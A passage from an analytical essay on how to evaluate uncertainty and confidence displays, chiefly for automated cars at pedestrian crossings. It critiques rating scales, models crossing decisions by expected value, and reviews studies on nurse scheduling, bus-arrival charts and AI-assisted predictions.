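| UEQ scale | Example word pair | Closest criterion | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Annoying / enjoyable | None | Measures general liking |
| Perspicuity | Confusing / clear | Clarity | Covers the whole product |
| Efficiency | Slow / fast | Intuitiveness, in part | May reflect the car's speed instead of reading effort |
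| Dependability | Unpredictable / predictable | None | Covers the car's behaviour as well as its signal |
| Stimulation | Boring / exciting | None | Excitement is not a goal when crossing a road |
| Novelty | Usual / leading edge | None | May conflict with intuitiveness |

Perspicuity is the rating closest to clarity, but it measures how easy the whole product is to understand and learn. In the crossing experiment, the green projection alone could have made the encounter seem clear. The score also reflects what people think they understood, and they may be mistaken.

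Novelty may even count against an intuitive signal, because people may rate something familiar as "usual", which lowers the score.

HRI Scale Database's *User Experience Questionnaire* (2025) lists all 26 pairs, and none concerns whether people noticed a signal. A pedestrian who never saw the percentage could still rate the encounter as pleasant and easy to understand. The UEQ+ has an optional scale for intuitive use, but a separate test of noticing is still needed.

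The perceived-safety rating in the crossing experiment has the opposite problem, because one of its three questions was about how clearly people could perceive the car's signals. If researchers average the three answers, a signal that scores three points higher on that question alone gets a perceived-safety rating one point higher, even if nobody feels safer.

Luo and colleagues analysed user experience as a single overall score, which hides differences between the six scales. For example, two signals could each score 1 on four of the scales, while one scores 2 for perspicuity and 0 for novelty and the other scores the reverse. Both would average 1, although pedestrians would find the first much easier to understand.

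Weighting the scales by importance can show the difference between the two signals. If pedestrians rate the importance of perspicuity as 7 and that of novelty as 1, the weighted score for these two scales is (7 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.75 for the first signal and 0.25 for the second.

An overall score can also hide a specific benefit. In a study by Cumbal and colleagues, delivery robots seemed more predictable to participants when they showed their confidence, but most other ratings didn't change significantly. Participants also disagreed about whether the displays were useful. If a signal raised the UEQ's "predictable" rating by one point and changed nothing else, the dependability score would rise by 0.25, but the average of all 26 pairs would rise by only 0.04.

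### The reward for showing high confidence

In the crossing experiment, ratings of user experience, trust and perceived safety all rose when the car signalled high confidence. This creates a problem for a designer who uses such ratings to choose a signal:

1. The designer chooses the signal with the highest ratings.
2. People give higher ratings when the car signals more confidence.
3. The designer can increase the confidence that the car signals without making the car more reliable.

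The designer therefore has an incentive to show high confidence whether or not it is true.

Suppose a car is right 90% of the time in half of its encounters and 20% of the time in the other half. An accurate display shows "90%" in the first half and "20%" in the second, and pedestrians' trust ratings average 5 and 4 out of 7, or 4.5 overall. A display that always shows "90%" averages 5. It scores half a point higher, although the car is right in only 55% of encounters and the display overstates the car's reliability by 35 percentage points on average.

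The crossing experiment supports the second step but does not show how much the percentages themselves mattered. The published main effects combine the percentages with the motion signals, and the rougher braking at low confidence could have lowered the ratings regardless of what people thought it meant. However, the effect of confidence level did not differ significantly between display and motion for any of these three ratings.

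It is reasonable to trust a car less when it shows "20%", so the lower rating is not a fault in the design. A warning should make people more cautious, and if their trust stayed the same, they might not have understood it. An accurate warning could also lower the UEQ's dependability score, because that scale includes the pair "not secure / secure".

Designers could also raise trust by not showing uncertainty at all. Peintner and colleagues (2022) tested confidence bars and percentages for people inside automated cars. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that both formats reduced trust and increased interaction time compared with no such display. The percentage at the crossing received higher trust ratings in a comparison with uneven braking, so the two results do not conflict.

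Other studies of people in cars have found different effects. Jansen and colleagues describe an experiment by Beller and colleagues (2013) in which a humanlike symbol for the system's limits increased trust, and one by Helldin and colleagues (2013) in which bars reduced it. Jansen and colleagues suggest that abstract bars may reduce trust because they do not show what causes the uncertainty. The lower trust in these studies was a problem only if the cars were reliable enough to justify more trust.

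One objection to the argument is that false confidence would eventually be costly, because people would notice the errors and stop trusting the system. In the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, finding out whether an answer was right affected trust far more than the confidence signal did. But pedestrians get much less feedback. Suppose a car claims to be right 90% of the time but is right only 80% of the time, and a pedestrian can somehow tell whenever it is wrong. After ten encounters, the chance that the pedestrian has seen no more than one error is

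0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.38.

More than a third of such pedestrians would therefore have seen no evidence against the claim. In reality, most would not know whether the car had judged the scene correctly, and a serious error might injure someone before they could learn from it.

### How to use the ratings

Ratings still provide information that comprehension tests do not. People who find a signal irritating or frightening may ignore it or object to having it on their streets, even if they understand it. A city considering such displays would want to know that they made some participants at the crossing feel less safe. Designers could set a minimum level of acceptability and choose among the signals that meet it by testing whether people notice and understand them.

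Researchers should compare designs at the same confidence level, 90% with 90% and 20% with 20%, as the crossing experiment did for display and motion. If they compared one signal at 90% with another at 20%, they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the confidence level.

Comparing displays at the same confidence level works well for ratings of annoyance or attractiveness, but it is not enough for trust. People may trust one "20%" display more than another because they like its design or because they did not understand the warning. Researchers therefore also have to compare trust with the system's actual reliability.

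Researchers cannot make this comparison directly with an ordinary trust scale, because a rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular success rate. They could instead ask, "Out of 100 cars showing this message, how many would stop?" The table gives imaginary answers for two designs that show a car's confidence that it will stop.

| Message | Cars that actually stop, out of 100 | Expected with design A | Expected with design B |
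|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| "20%" | 20 | 30 | 60 |

People trust design B more, but design A is better because it gives them more accurate expectations. On average, they expect 77.5 cars to stop with B and 57.5 with A, and these expectations are off by an average of 22.5 cars with B and 7.5 with A. At 90% confidence, people's expectations are equally accurate with both designs, so a test limited to high confidence would have missed the problem with B.

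### A misread display in nurse scheduling

An uncertainty display can confuse people without significantly changing their ratings of the product. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital professionals, of whom 12 were ward managers or assistant managers and four were registered nurses. The participants were experts in scheduling or worked under the resulting schedules, and they could study the screen for much longer than a pedestrian can study a car.

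The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Participants used three versions of it. One showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band, wider on days when the forecast was less certain, and a button that opened an explanation. The third also showed how accurate earlier forecasts had been.

Participants were good at finding the days when the schedule needed changing, but they had trouble reading the uncertainty. Many looked at the highest or lowest point of the uncertainty band instead of its width, even after reading the explanation. Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, combining how many of the right days people found with how many of their choices were right. The average score was at least 0.94 for finding days that needed action, but 0.38 with the basic band for finding the days when the forecast of staffing needs was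 most certain.

The table shows the average ratings for each version. The short UEQ runs from −3 to +3, and the other two ratings from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own decision | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Short UEQ, overall | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| Short UEQ, pragmatic | 1.56 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Short UEQ, hedonic | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
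| Trust | 4.97 | 4.80 | 5.00 |

Participants were significantly less confident in their decisions with the basic band than with the line alone. None of the UEQ or trust scores differed significantly between versions. A researcher who relied on those scores might have concluded that the band did no harm, but participants often misread it and made 23 negative and five positive comments about it or its explanation.

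Pragmatic quality on the UEQ fell by 0.44 points when the tool added the basic band, but hedonic quality hardly changed, so the overall score fell by only 0.21. Even the larger drop could be due to chance. With 16 participants, a simple comparison of two versions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.75 times its standard deviation across people. The study therefore does not rule out that the band harmed user experience.

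People should be less confident in a decision when a forecast is uncertain, but so many participants had misunderstood the band that their drop in confidence is hard to see as a sensible response. Their confidence also had no significant relationship with how well they answered the questions that appeared in all three versions.

Participants who gave the tool higher UEQ scores also tended to trust it more (correlation 0.57). The reported significance levels suggest that this analysis treated the 80 questionnaires from 16 people as if they came from 80 different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Rollwagen and colleagues recommended designing for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust, partly because one participant said they trusted the system completely.

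### Trust in speech, text and charts

High trust does not guarantee good decisions. In Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, online participants ran an imaginary road-maintenance company and decided on each of 12 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a night when the roads froze cost $3,000. If p is the probability of freezing, salting is cheaper on average when

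3,000 × p > 1,000, or p > 1/3.

Participants received uncertain temperature forecasts as synthetic speech, text or charts. Some versions also signalled uncertainty with words like "might" or pauses before numbers. The researchers measured trust by asking how useful, clear and accurate the forecasts were. Their trust score therefore overlaps with clarity, and a pleasant-sounding forecast could have scored well even if people didn't think it was more reliable.

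In the first experiment, the 109 participants trusted speech most, rating their trust in it 9–17% higher than in text and 6–14% higher than in charts. But people who heard the forecasts took more risks than people who saw charts. They became more likely to salt than not only when the forecast was 0.4 to 0.5°F colder than the best switching point, while people who saw charts switched within about 0.1°F of that point. Decisions were still mostly good in all formats.

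Text had the reverse problem, because people made about as many good decisions with it as with charts but were less confident in them. A designer who chose the format with the highest trust would have picked speech, and one who chose by confidence would have rejected text, but neither rating matched how well people decided.

In a second experiment with 396 participants, speech did not lead to riskier decisions as it had in the first. People still trusted speech more than charts, and those who read text were again less confident, this time compared with those who heard speech. The evidence that speech leads to worse decisions is therefore weak, but people did not make better decisions with speech in either experiment, even though they trusted it more.

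Extra signs of uncertainty had little consistent effect on trust. In the second experiment, people trusted the plainest text most and text with many italicised expressions of doubt least. But trust did not fall steadily as text became more hesitant, and the extra signs had no significant effect on trust in speech or charts. The link between apparent certainty and trust thus depends on the signal and the setting. These participants could replay or reread the forecasts, and the stakes were small, with a bonus of five cents for every $1,000 left in their imaginary budget.

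### How ratings change over several days

People's first reaction to an uncertainty signal may not last. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of real drives every morning and evening for three days, as if they were passengers in an automated car. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, people and signs that computer-vision models had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the system predicted they would cross. Participants could see the system's weaknesses when it missed someone, labelled an object wrongly or kept changing its prediction, but the display did not state a confidence level.

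On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Between the first and third days, perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3, and predictability rose from 3.83 to 4.05 out of 5. Mental workload and situation awareness (people's sense of what was happening around them) did not change significantly.

The researchers suggested that repeated exposure may help people form realistic expectations. However, everyone saw the overlays, so the experiment cannot show that the overlays caused the rise in trust. People may have become more comfortable simply because they had watched several drives without an accident. The models also stayed the same throughout, so trust rose even though the system had not become more reliable.

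Some answers suggest that participants may have trusted the system too much. Their average agreement that the car recognised all vehicles perfectly in every situation was between 5.6 and 5.9 out of 7, although no current detection system can do this. Yet some participants noticed errors and said that these damaged their trust. One pointed out that the system had labelled a statue as a person, and others complained about flickering icons, which gave one person headaches. Average ratings can therefore rise even when some participants have good reasons to doubt the system.

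Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, went further and used ratings to design the display. The 74 participants watched simulated rides in an automated car. Some had a display that experts or the participants themselves had designed, and some had no display. For the others, a computer program adjusted 16 settings, such as whether to show other vehicles' predicted paths and how transparent to make them. After each 33-second ride, the participant rated qualities such as trust, perceived safety, mental effort and attractiveness. The program used these ratings to predict which design might get better ratings and tried it on the next ride.

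On the second and third days, the program made one more adjustment each day for some participants with displays, while the others kept their first-day design. The table shows average ratings in the group whose displays kept changing.

| Rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
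| Visual appeal (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Across the three days, this group rated the display's usefulness at an average of 6.29 out of 7, compared with 4.93 in the group whose designs stayed the same. Mental effort and perceived safety improved mostly between the first and second days, which the researchers thought might be a novelty effect. Trust and visual appeal continued to improve on the third day. Three sessions are too few to show whether any of these gains would last for months.

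All the outcomes were participants' own opinions. Colley and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured actual safety or situation awareness, and that the changes to the display might affect how well people monitor the car. Seven of the 16 settings turned a piece of information on or off, so the program could have raised ratings by hiding useful but unsettling information. The researchers did not test whether this happened.

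The program could not change the confidence percentage the car displayed. If a developer let it adjust that percentage, and people responded as they did at the crossing, the program would learn to show higher figures. A designer who chooses signals by their ratings has the same incentive, but here the public could be misled without anyone deciding to do it. Developers could prevent this by basing the percentage on the system's tested reliability and letting the program adjust only the display's appearance, within limits that keep the figure legible.

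## Does the signal improve the decision?

A signal is usable if it helps people make better choices in the time they have. Visibility, clarity and intuitiveness make this more likely but don't guarantee it. A pedestrian who immediately notices and fully understands a car's confidence level doesn't make a better choice if they would have waited for the car to stop anyway. To test whether a signal is usable, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't, and they need a standard for what counts as a better choice.

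### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Taking an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain is sensible, even if the day turns out dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use a similar case to argue that researchers should judge a choice by its expected result, not its actual one. The expected result is the average the person would get by making that choice many times in the same situation with the same information, and the right choice is the one with the best average.

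At a pedestrian crossing, the quality of a decision can differ greatly from its outcome. If a car has a 60% chance of stopping, a pedestrian who waits will see it stop three times out of five and may feel overcautious, although waiting was right. Stepping out may be reasonable when the chance is 99%, but one time in a hundred the car will not stop.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a choice wrong only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the right one. Participants need to know what they can do, what might turn out to be true and how the researchers will score each result. They also need a way to work out how likely each possibility is once they have seen the signal. If the signal doesn't give that probability directly, participants have to know how common each possibility is and how often each signal appears with it.

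One of their examples is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking a punctual flight earns 0.5 points and booking a delayed one costs 1. Turning down a punctual flight costs 0.5 and turning down a delayed one earns 0.8. If p is the chance of a delay, booking is better when

0.5(1 − p) − p > −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p, or p < 0.36.

A person who books at a 30% chance of delay has therefore chosen well, even if the flight is delayed. In another version, participants see an AI system's prediction and "the model's confidence in its prediction", but nobody tells them how common delays are or exactly what the confidence refers to. Hullman and colleagues argue against calling it over-reliance when these participants follow wrong predictions, because even a rational person could not have worked out when to follow the advice.

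They then checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Reports that people rely too much or too little on AI are therefore often less well supported than they seem.

The same framework helps identify where a decision goes wrong. A pedestrian may start with a wrong idea of how often driverless cars stop, fail to take in the signal, take it in but adjust their expectations too little, or expect the right thing and still choose badly. Visibility, clarity and intuitiveness mostly concern whether people take in the signal, so even a clear "60%" will not help someone convinced that driverless cars always stop.

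### What a signal is worth at the kerb

A simplified example shows how much a signal can help. Suppose half of the cars that approach a crossing have a 0.99 chance of stopping and the other half have a 0.60 chance. Crossing safely is worth 1 point, waiting is worth 0 and a collision costs 20. Anyone who steps out in front of a car that does not stop is hit. The expected values of crossing are:

High-confidence car: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.79

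Low-confidence car: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−20) = −7.40

Without a signal, a pedestrian cannot tell the high-confidence cars from the others. Crossing then scores about −3.3 on average, so it is better to wait, which scores 0. A pedestrian who reads an accurate signal perfectly can cross in front of the high-confidence cars, scoring 0.79, and wait for the others, scoring 0. The average is 0.79 / 2 = 0.395.

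Few signals reach everyone, and each of the two imaginary displays compared earlier reached about 43% of pedestrians in time. If everyone else waits, the average value falls to 0.43 × 0.395, or about 0.17. The signal is still better than no signal, because people who miss it do what they would have done without it.

People who misread the signal may do something worse. The table also includes a group who take any message on the car to mean it is safe to cross.

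| Use the signal correctly | Cross whatever it shows | Wait whatever it shows | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.395 |
| 43% | 0% | 57% | 0.17 |
| 43% | 5% | 52% | 0.00 |
| 43% | 10% | 47% | −0.16 |

Each pedestrian who crosses regardless of the signal loses 3.3 points on average, more than eight times what a correct reader gains. If 5% of pedestrians do this, their losses cancel out the benefit to the 43% who read the signal correctly. If 10% do, pedestrians as a group would be better off without the signal.

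This changes the comparison between display A, which was noticeable but often misread, and display B, which was clearer but often missed. If one in five people who misread either display takes it as permission to cross, display A has an average value of about −0.14 and display B about +0.09, although almost the same number of people read each one correctly in time. When a mistake is this serious, designers should make sure people understand a signal before they make it more noticeable.

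The benefit also depends on what people would do without the signal, and it is largest for people who trust the cars too much. Someone who trusts driverless cars so much that they always step out scores −3.3 on average. If an accurate warning persuades them to wait for the low-confidence cars, their score rises to 0.395, a gain of 3.7 points. For a person who would have waited, the gain is only 0.395.

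### How much confidence is enough

With the same points, crossing is better than waiting only if

p − 20(1 − p) > 0, or p > 20/21 ≈ 0.952,

where p is the chance that the car will stop. A 90% chance is not enough, because crossing would then be worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If the "90%" and "20%" in the crossing experiment had stated the chance of stopping, both would have been reasons to wait. A display that can show only those two figures would not help a pedestrian with these priorities to choose between crossing and waiting, however well they read it.

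The 20-point penalty is also small for being hit by a car. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a short wait, the pedestrian should cross only when the chance that the car will stop is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Even the high-confidence cars in the example would not meet that threshold. A developer would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a car stops at least 99.9% of the time.

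The calculation is harsh because it assumes that the pedestrian makes one decision and cannot take it back. Real pedestrians can step out slowly, keep watching the car and retreat, and the car may brake late instead of not at all. Still, it may be sensible for many people to wait until the car has almost stopped, and by then they hardly need a confidence level. A low figure could be useful as a warning to anyone about to cross sooner.

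### A car that always stops

The car stopped in every rated trial of the crossing experiment, whichever percentage it showed, so the percentage did not help predict whether it would stop. Under the same scoring, a participant who ignored the display and always crossed would have averaged 1 point, while one who noticed the display, understood it and sensibly waited at "20%" would have averaged 0.5.

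Luo and colleagues asked participants to assess whether it was safe before they crossed, but analysed only ratings and interviews. Even a record of crossing decisions could not have shown that the signal improved them, because participants were not told how often cars stopped at each confidence level and never rated a car without an uncertainty signal. One participant said that if the car showed it was uncertain, "I can adjust my actions accordingly", which is a plausible account of how a signal could help but describes only an intention.

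Real cars may also stop when their confidence is low. If they do so reliably, a pedestrian has no reason to wait then. The percentage matters for safety only if it predicts how the car will behave or bears on something else the pedestrian should know, such as whether the car has detected the child behind them.

Researchers could test decisions on a virtual street where cars stop as often as their displays indicate. Participants would earn points for crossing and lose many more for a collision, and some would see cars that display no confidence level. The researchers should score each choice by its expected points, not its outcome. A person who crosses ten times in front of cars with a 99% chance of stopping has about a 10% chance of at least one collision. If each safe crossing earns one point and a collision loses 20, a single collision would leave them with −11 points after ten good decisions.

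### Drivers who take back control

Most measurements of how uncertainty signals affect behaviour come from studies of automated driving, where the driver may have to take over from the car. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested 59 drivers in a simulator and showed some of them seven bars indicating how well the car could drive itself. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less and took over faster when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road.

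*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a schematic uncertain face that appeared in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had a longer time to collision (the number of seconds before the car would hit an obstacle at its current speed). They also knew more about the system's fallibility than the other drivers did, but trusted it more. Both signals made drivers safer, but one raised trust and the other lowered it, so a change in average trust does not show whether a signal has improved decisions.

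*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports a more detailed test of the heartbeat display that Kunze later compared with a light strip. Thirty-four drivers spent 20 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, working on a visual search task while the car drove at 70 mph through fog of varying thickness. For about half of them, the displayed heartbeat sped up as visibility fell. In thick fog, the simulated car then approached a stopped vehicle while another car was passing on the right, and it told the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision.

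| Measure | With the display | Without it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | Yes |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | Yes |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | No |

Drivers with the display did not react significantly faster, but they steered more gently and kept further from danger. They were probably better prepared. In the 40 seconds before the takeover, they gave much more of their attention to the road than in the 40 seconds before that, whereas the other group's attention hardly changed. Earlier in the drive, when the researchers froze the simulation without warning, drivers with the display had also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly.

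Both groups could see the fog, but only drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, and only they slowed down on the search task. The display apparently helped them connect the fog with the limits of the automation. A pedestrian at night might likewise know that it is dark without realising that darkness affects the car's sensors.

Despite this benefit, drivers with the display reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even when visibility was good and the display showed its lowest level of uncertainty. They disliked having to keep checking it. Just before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at it.

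The experiment included only one failure per driver, which came when the display showed the greatest uncertainty. It could not show whether people would still respond after many warnings with no failure. The drivers knew in advance what the heartbeat meant and had practised in the simulator for at least half an hour. Their task was also easier than a pedestrian's. Looking up at the road takes little effort and is a safe response to almost any warning, whereas a pedestrian has to choose between crossing and waiting.

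### Catching a bus

Studies of bus riders come closer to everyday decisions by untrained people. Many apps predict when a bus will arrive but do not show how uncertain the prediction is. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 172 users of one such app, OneBusAway. Riders' worst experiences often involved buses that came earlier than predicted, much later or not at all.

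The researchers designed a chart called a quantile dotplot, which places a fixed number of dots along a timeline of possible bus arrival times. If there are 20 dots, each stands for a 1-in-20 chance. If two of them fall before the time a rider plans to reach the stop, the rider has a 10% chance of missing the bus. People can count the dots instead of estimating an area under a curve.

After a brief tutorial, 541 people, 90% of whom already used the app, estimated probabilities from several kinds of chart. Their estimates were most consistent when they used the 20-dot chart, and about 1.15 times as precise as with a smooth curve. Estimates from a 100-dot chart were no more precise than those from the curve, possibly because people stopped counting. Kay and colleagues showed that people could read the dots, but did not ask them to choose when to leave.

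In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested that choice. They randomly assigned 408 online workers to different displays, including one that gave only the bus's predicted arrival time. In each of 40 rounds, participants decided when to go to the stop, then found out whether they had caught the bus. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute at home and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the stop. The coins counted towards their pay.

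The researchers scored each decision as

decision quality = expected coins from the chosen time / expected coins from the best possible time.

A rider who chose well but had bad luck still gets a high score. This is consistent with a principle that Hullman, who worked on both bus studies, later set out with her colleagues.

By the last round, people who saw 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible result, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time (95% confidence interval: 2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent. The gain is modest because people already decided fairly well with a plain prediction, but it is direct evidence that an uncertainty display can help untrained people choose better.

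Sentences helped less reliably than dots did. Participants who read that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at a certain time or later did little better than people with no uncertainty information. Similar sentences that used 60% or 99% worked nearly as well as the better charts. It is hard to explain why 85% did worse than both a lower and a higher figure, but the result suggests that a clear percentage does not always help. The right figure depends on the decision, as the 95.2% threshold at the crossing also illustrates.

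Participants decided almost as well with a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus as with the dots, although earlier researchers had found that the public had difficulty with such charts. Participants had 40 chances to learn from their results, and decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment. A signal that is not intuitive can therefore become usable with practice and quick feedback. The session took 10 minutes on average, so rounds averaged at most 15 seconds. That is still two or three times as long as a car takes to stop, and pedestrians rarely get such feedback.

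### Following advice from AI

Showing uncertainty can also help people who use AI predictions, although the evidence is less clear than for bus times. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues asked 445 online participants to make predictions about real people from descriptions, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group worked without AI, one saw an AI system's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a chart of its uncertainty. Each person made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

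The prediction alone greatly improved accuracy. Adding its uncertainty improved accuracy a little further (p = .049), by roughly a quarter of the typical spread between people who judged the same kind of case. People with the uncertainty chart did not take significantly longer, and their confidence in their own answers better predicted whether they were right.

In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty in one of four formats, and accuracy hardly differed between formats. This seems to conflict with the results for bus times, where the format mattered. One explanation is that the tasks need different amounts of detail. A rider has to find the chance that the bus will arrive before a particular minute, whereas someone with a yes-or-no prediction only has to see whether the system is fairly sure.

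The improvement is only limited evidence that showing uncertainty would help in real systems, because Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to make sure that the uncertainty estimates were good. This is impossible for new cases, where the correct answers aren't yet known. The researchers acknowledged that less accurate estimates might not help. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction, so almost everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

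That result follows from the task, in which both kinds of error counted equally and participants had no information that the AI lacked. A prediction that is 60% likely to be right is still the better bet, so lower confidence gives people no reason to reject it unless they know something more. The readers of chatbot answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were mostly in the same position. A signal that does little for accuracy in a quiz can still be valuable when one error is far worse than the other. For example, a pedestrian told that an approaching car is 60% likely to stop should wait, even if they know nothing else.

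Showing that uncertainty information changes how people think does not establish that it improves their decisions. Luo and colleagues cite research by Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) in which information about uncertainty encouraged people to reason more analytically and rely less on an AI system. Marusich and colleagues cite the same research as an example of work that focuses on qualitative or subjective assessments.

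### An instruction or a probability

The participant at the crossing who wanted to know only whether to cross had a reasonable objection, because a percentage leaves pedestrians to decide how much confidence is enough while a car approaches. An instruction makes that decision for them. In the simplified example, displaying "Cross" at 0.99 and "Wait" at 0.60 would have the same value as a percentage, 0.395, for a person who read it, and more people would probably read it in time. If 80% of pedestrians followed the instruction correctly and the rest waited, its value would be 0.32, compared with 0.17 for a percentage that only 43% could use.

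However, one instruction cannot suit everyone. Suppose a car has a 97% chance of stopping. For a pedestrian who loses 20 points in a collision, crossing is worth 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37. For a frail person who loses 50, it is worth 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53. Whether the car displays "Cross" or "Wait", the instruction would be wrong for one of them. Kay and colleagues rejected a similar design for their app, partly because it would need a lot of information about people's plans to tell them when to leave. A car likewise has no information about how fast a stranger walks or how much risk they will accept.

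People may also stop obeying instructions that seem mistaken. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who were given probabilities made better decisions than those who were told which choice was best. Kay and colleagues' explanation is that even the best advice sometimes leads to precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and after a few of these, people begin to ignore it. If a car displayed "Wait" whenever it had a 60% chance of stopping, it would stop three times out of five, and regular pedestrians might soon learn to disregard the message.

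This is the best evidence for leaving the choice to the person, but it comes from a task that gives people time to think. A pedestrian with five seconds at the kerb may not be able to turn a probability into a decision, and a wrong choice there is far more serious than wasting a load of salt. The advantage of probabilities has yet to be shown for pedestrians.

A car could instead display words that take the stakes into account. It might show "Stopping" only when its confidence was extremely high, and "May not stop" otherwise. The pedestrian would still make the decision but wouldn't have to interpret a number. The designer would have to choose the threshold, and it would make sense to set it to protect the most vulnerable people. With a threshold of 98%, a car that was 97% confident would show "May not stop". By waiting, the frail pedestrian would avoid an expected loss of 0.53 points, while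 the other would give up an expected gain of 0.37.

Another participant in the crossing experiment thought that cars should show their uncertainty "because the technology is still new". As cars become more reliable, the signal will change fewer decisions. If only one car in 100 had a 0.60 chance of stopping and the rest had 0.99, a pedestrian with the original priorities could cross without any signal and score about 0.71 on average. Reading the signal perfectly would raise this to 0.78, a gain of 0.07 instead of 0.395. The rare uncertain car would be just as dangerous as before, but pedestrians would have less reason to look for a warning.
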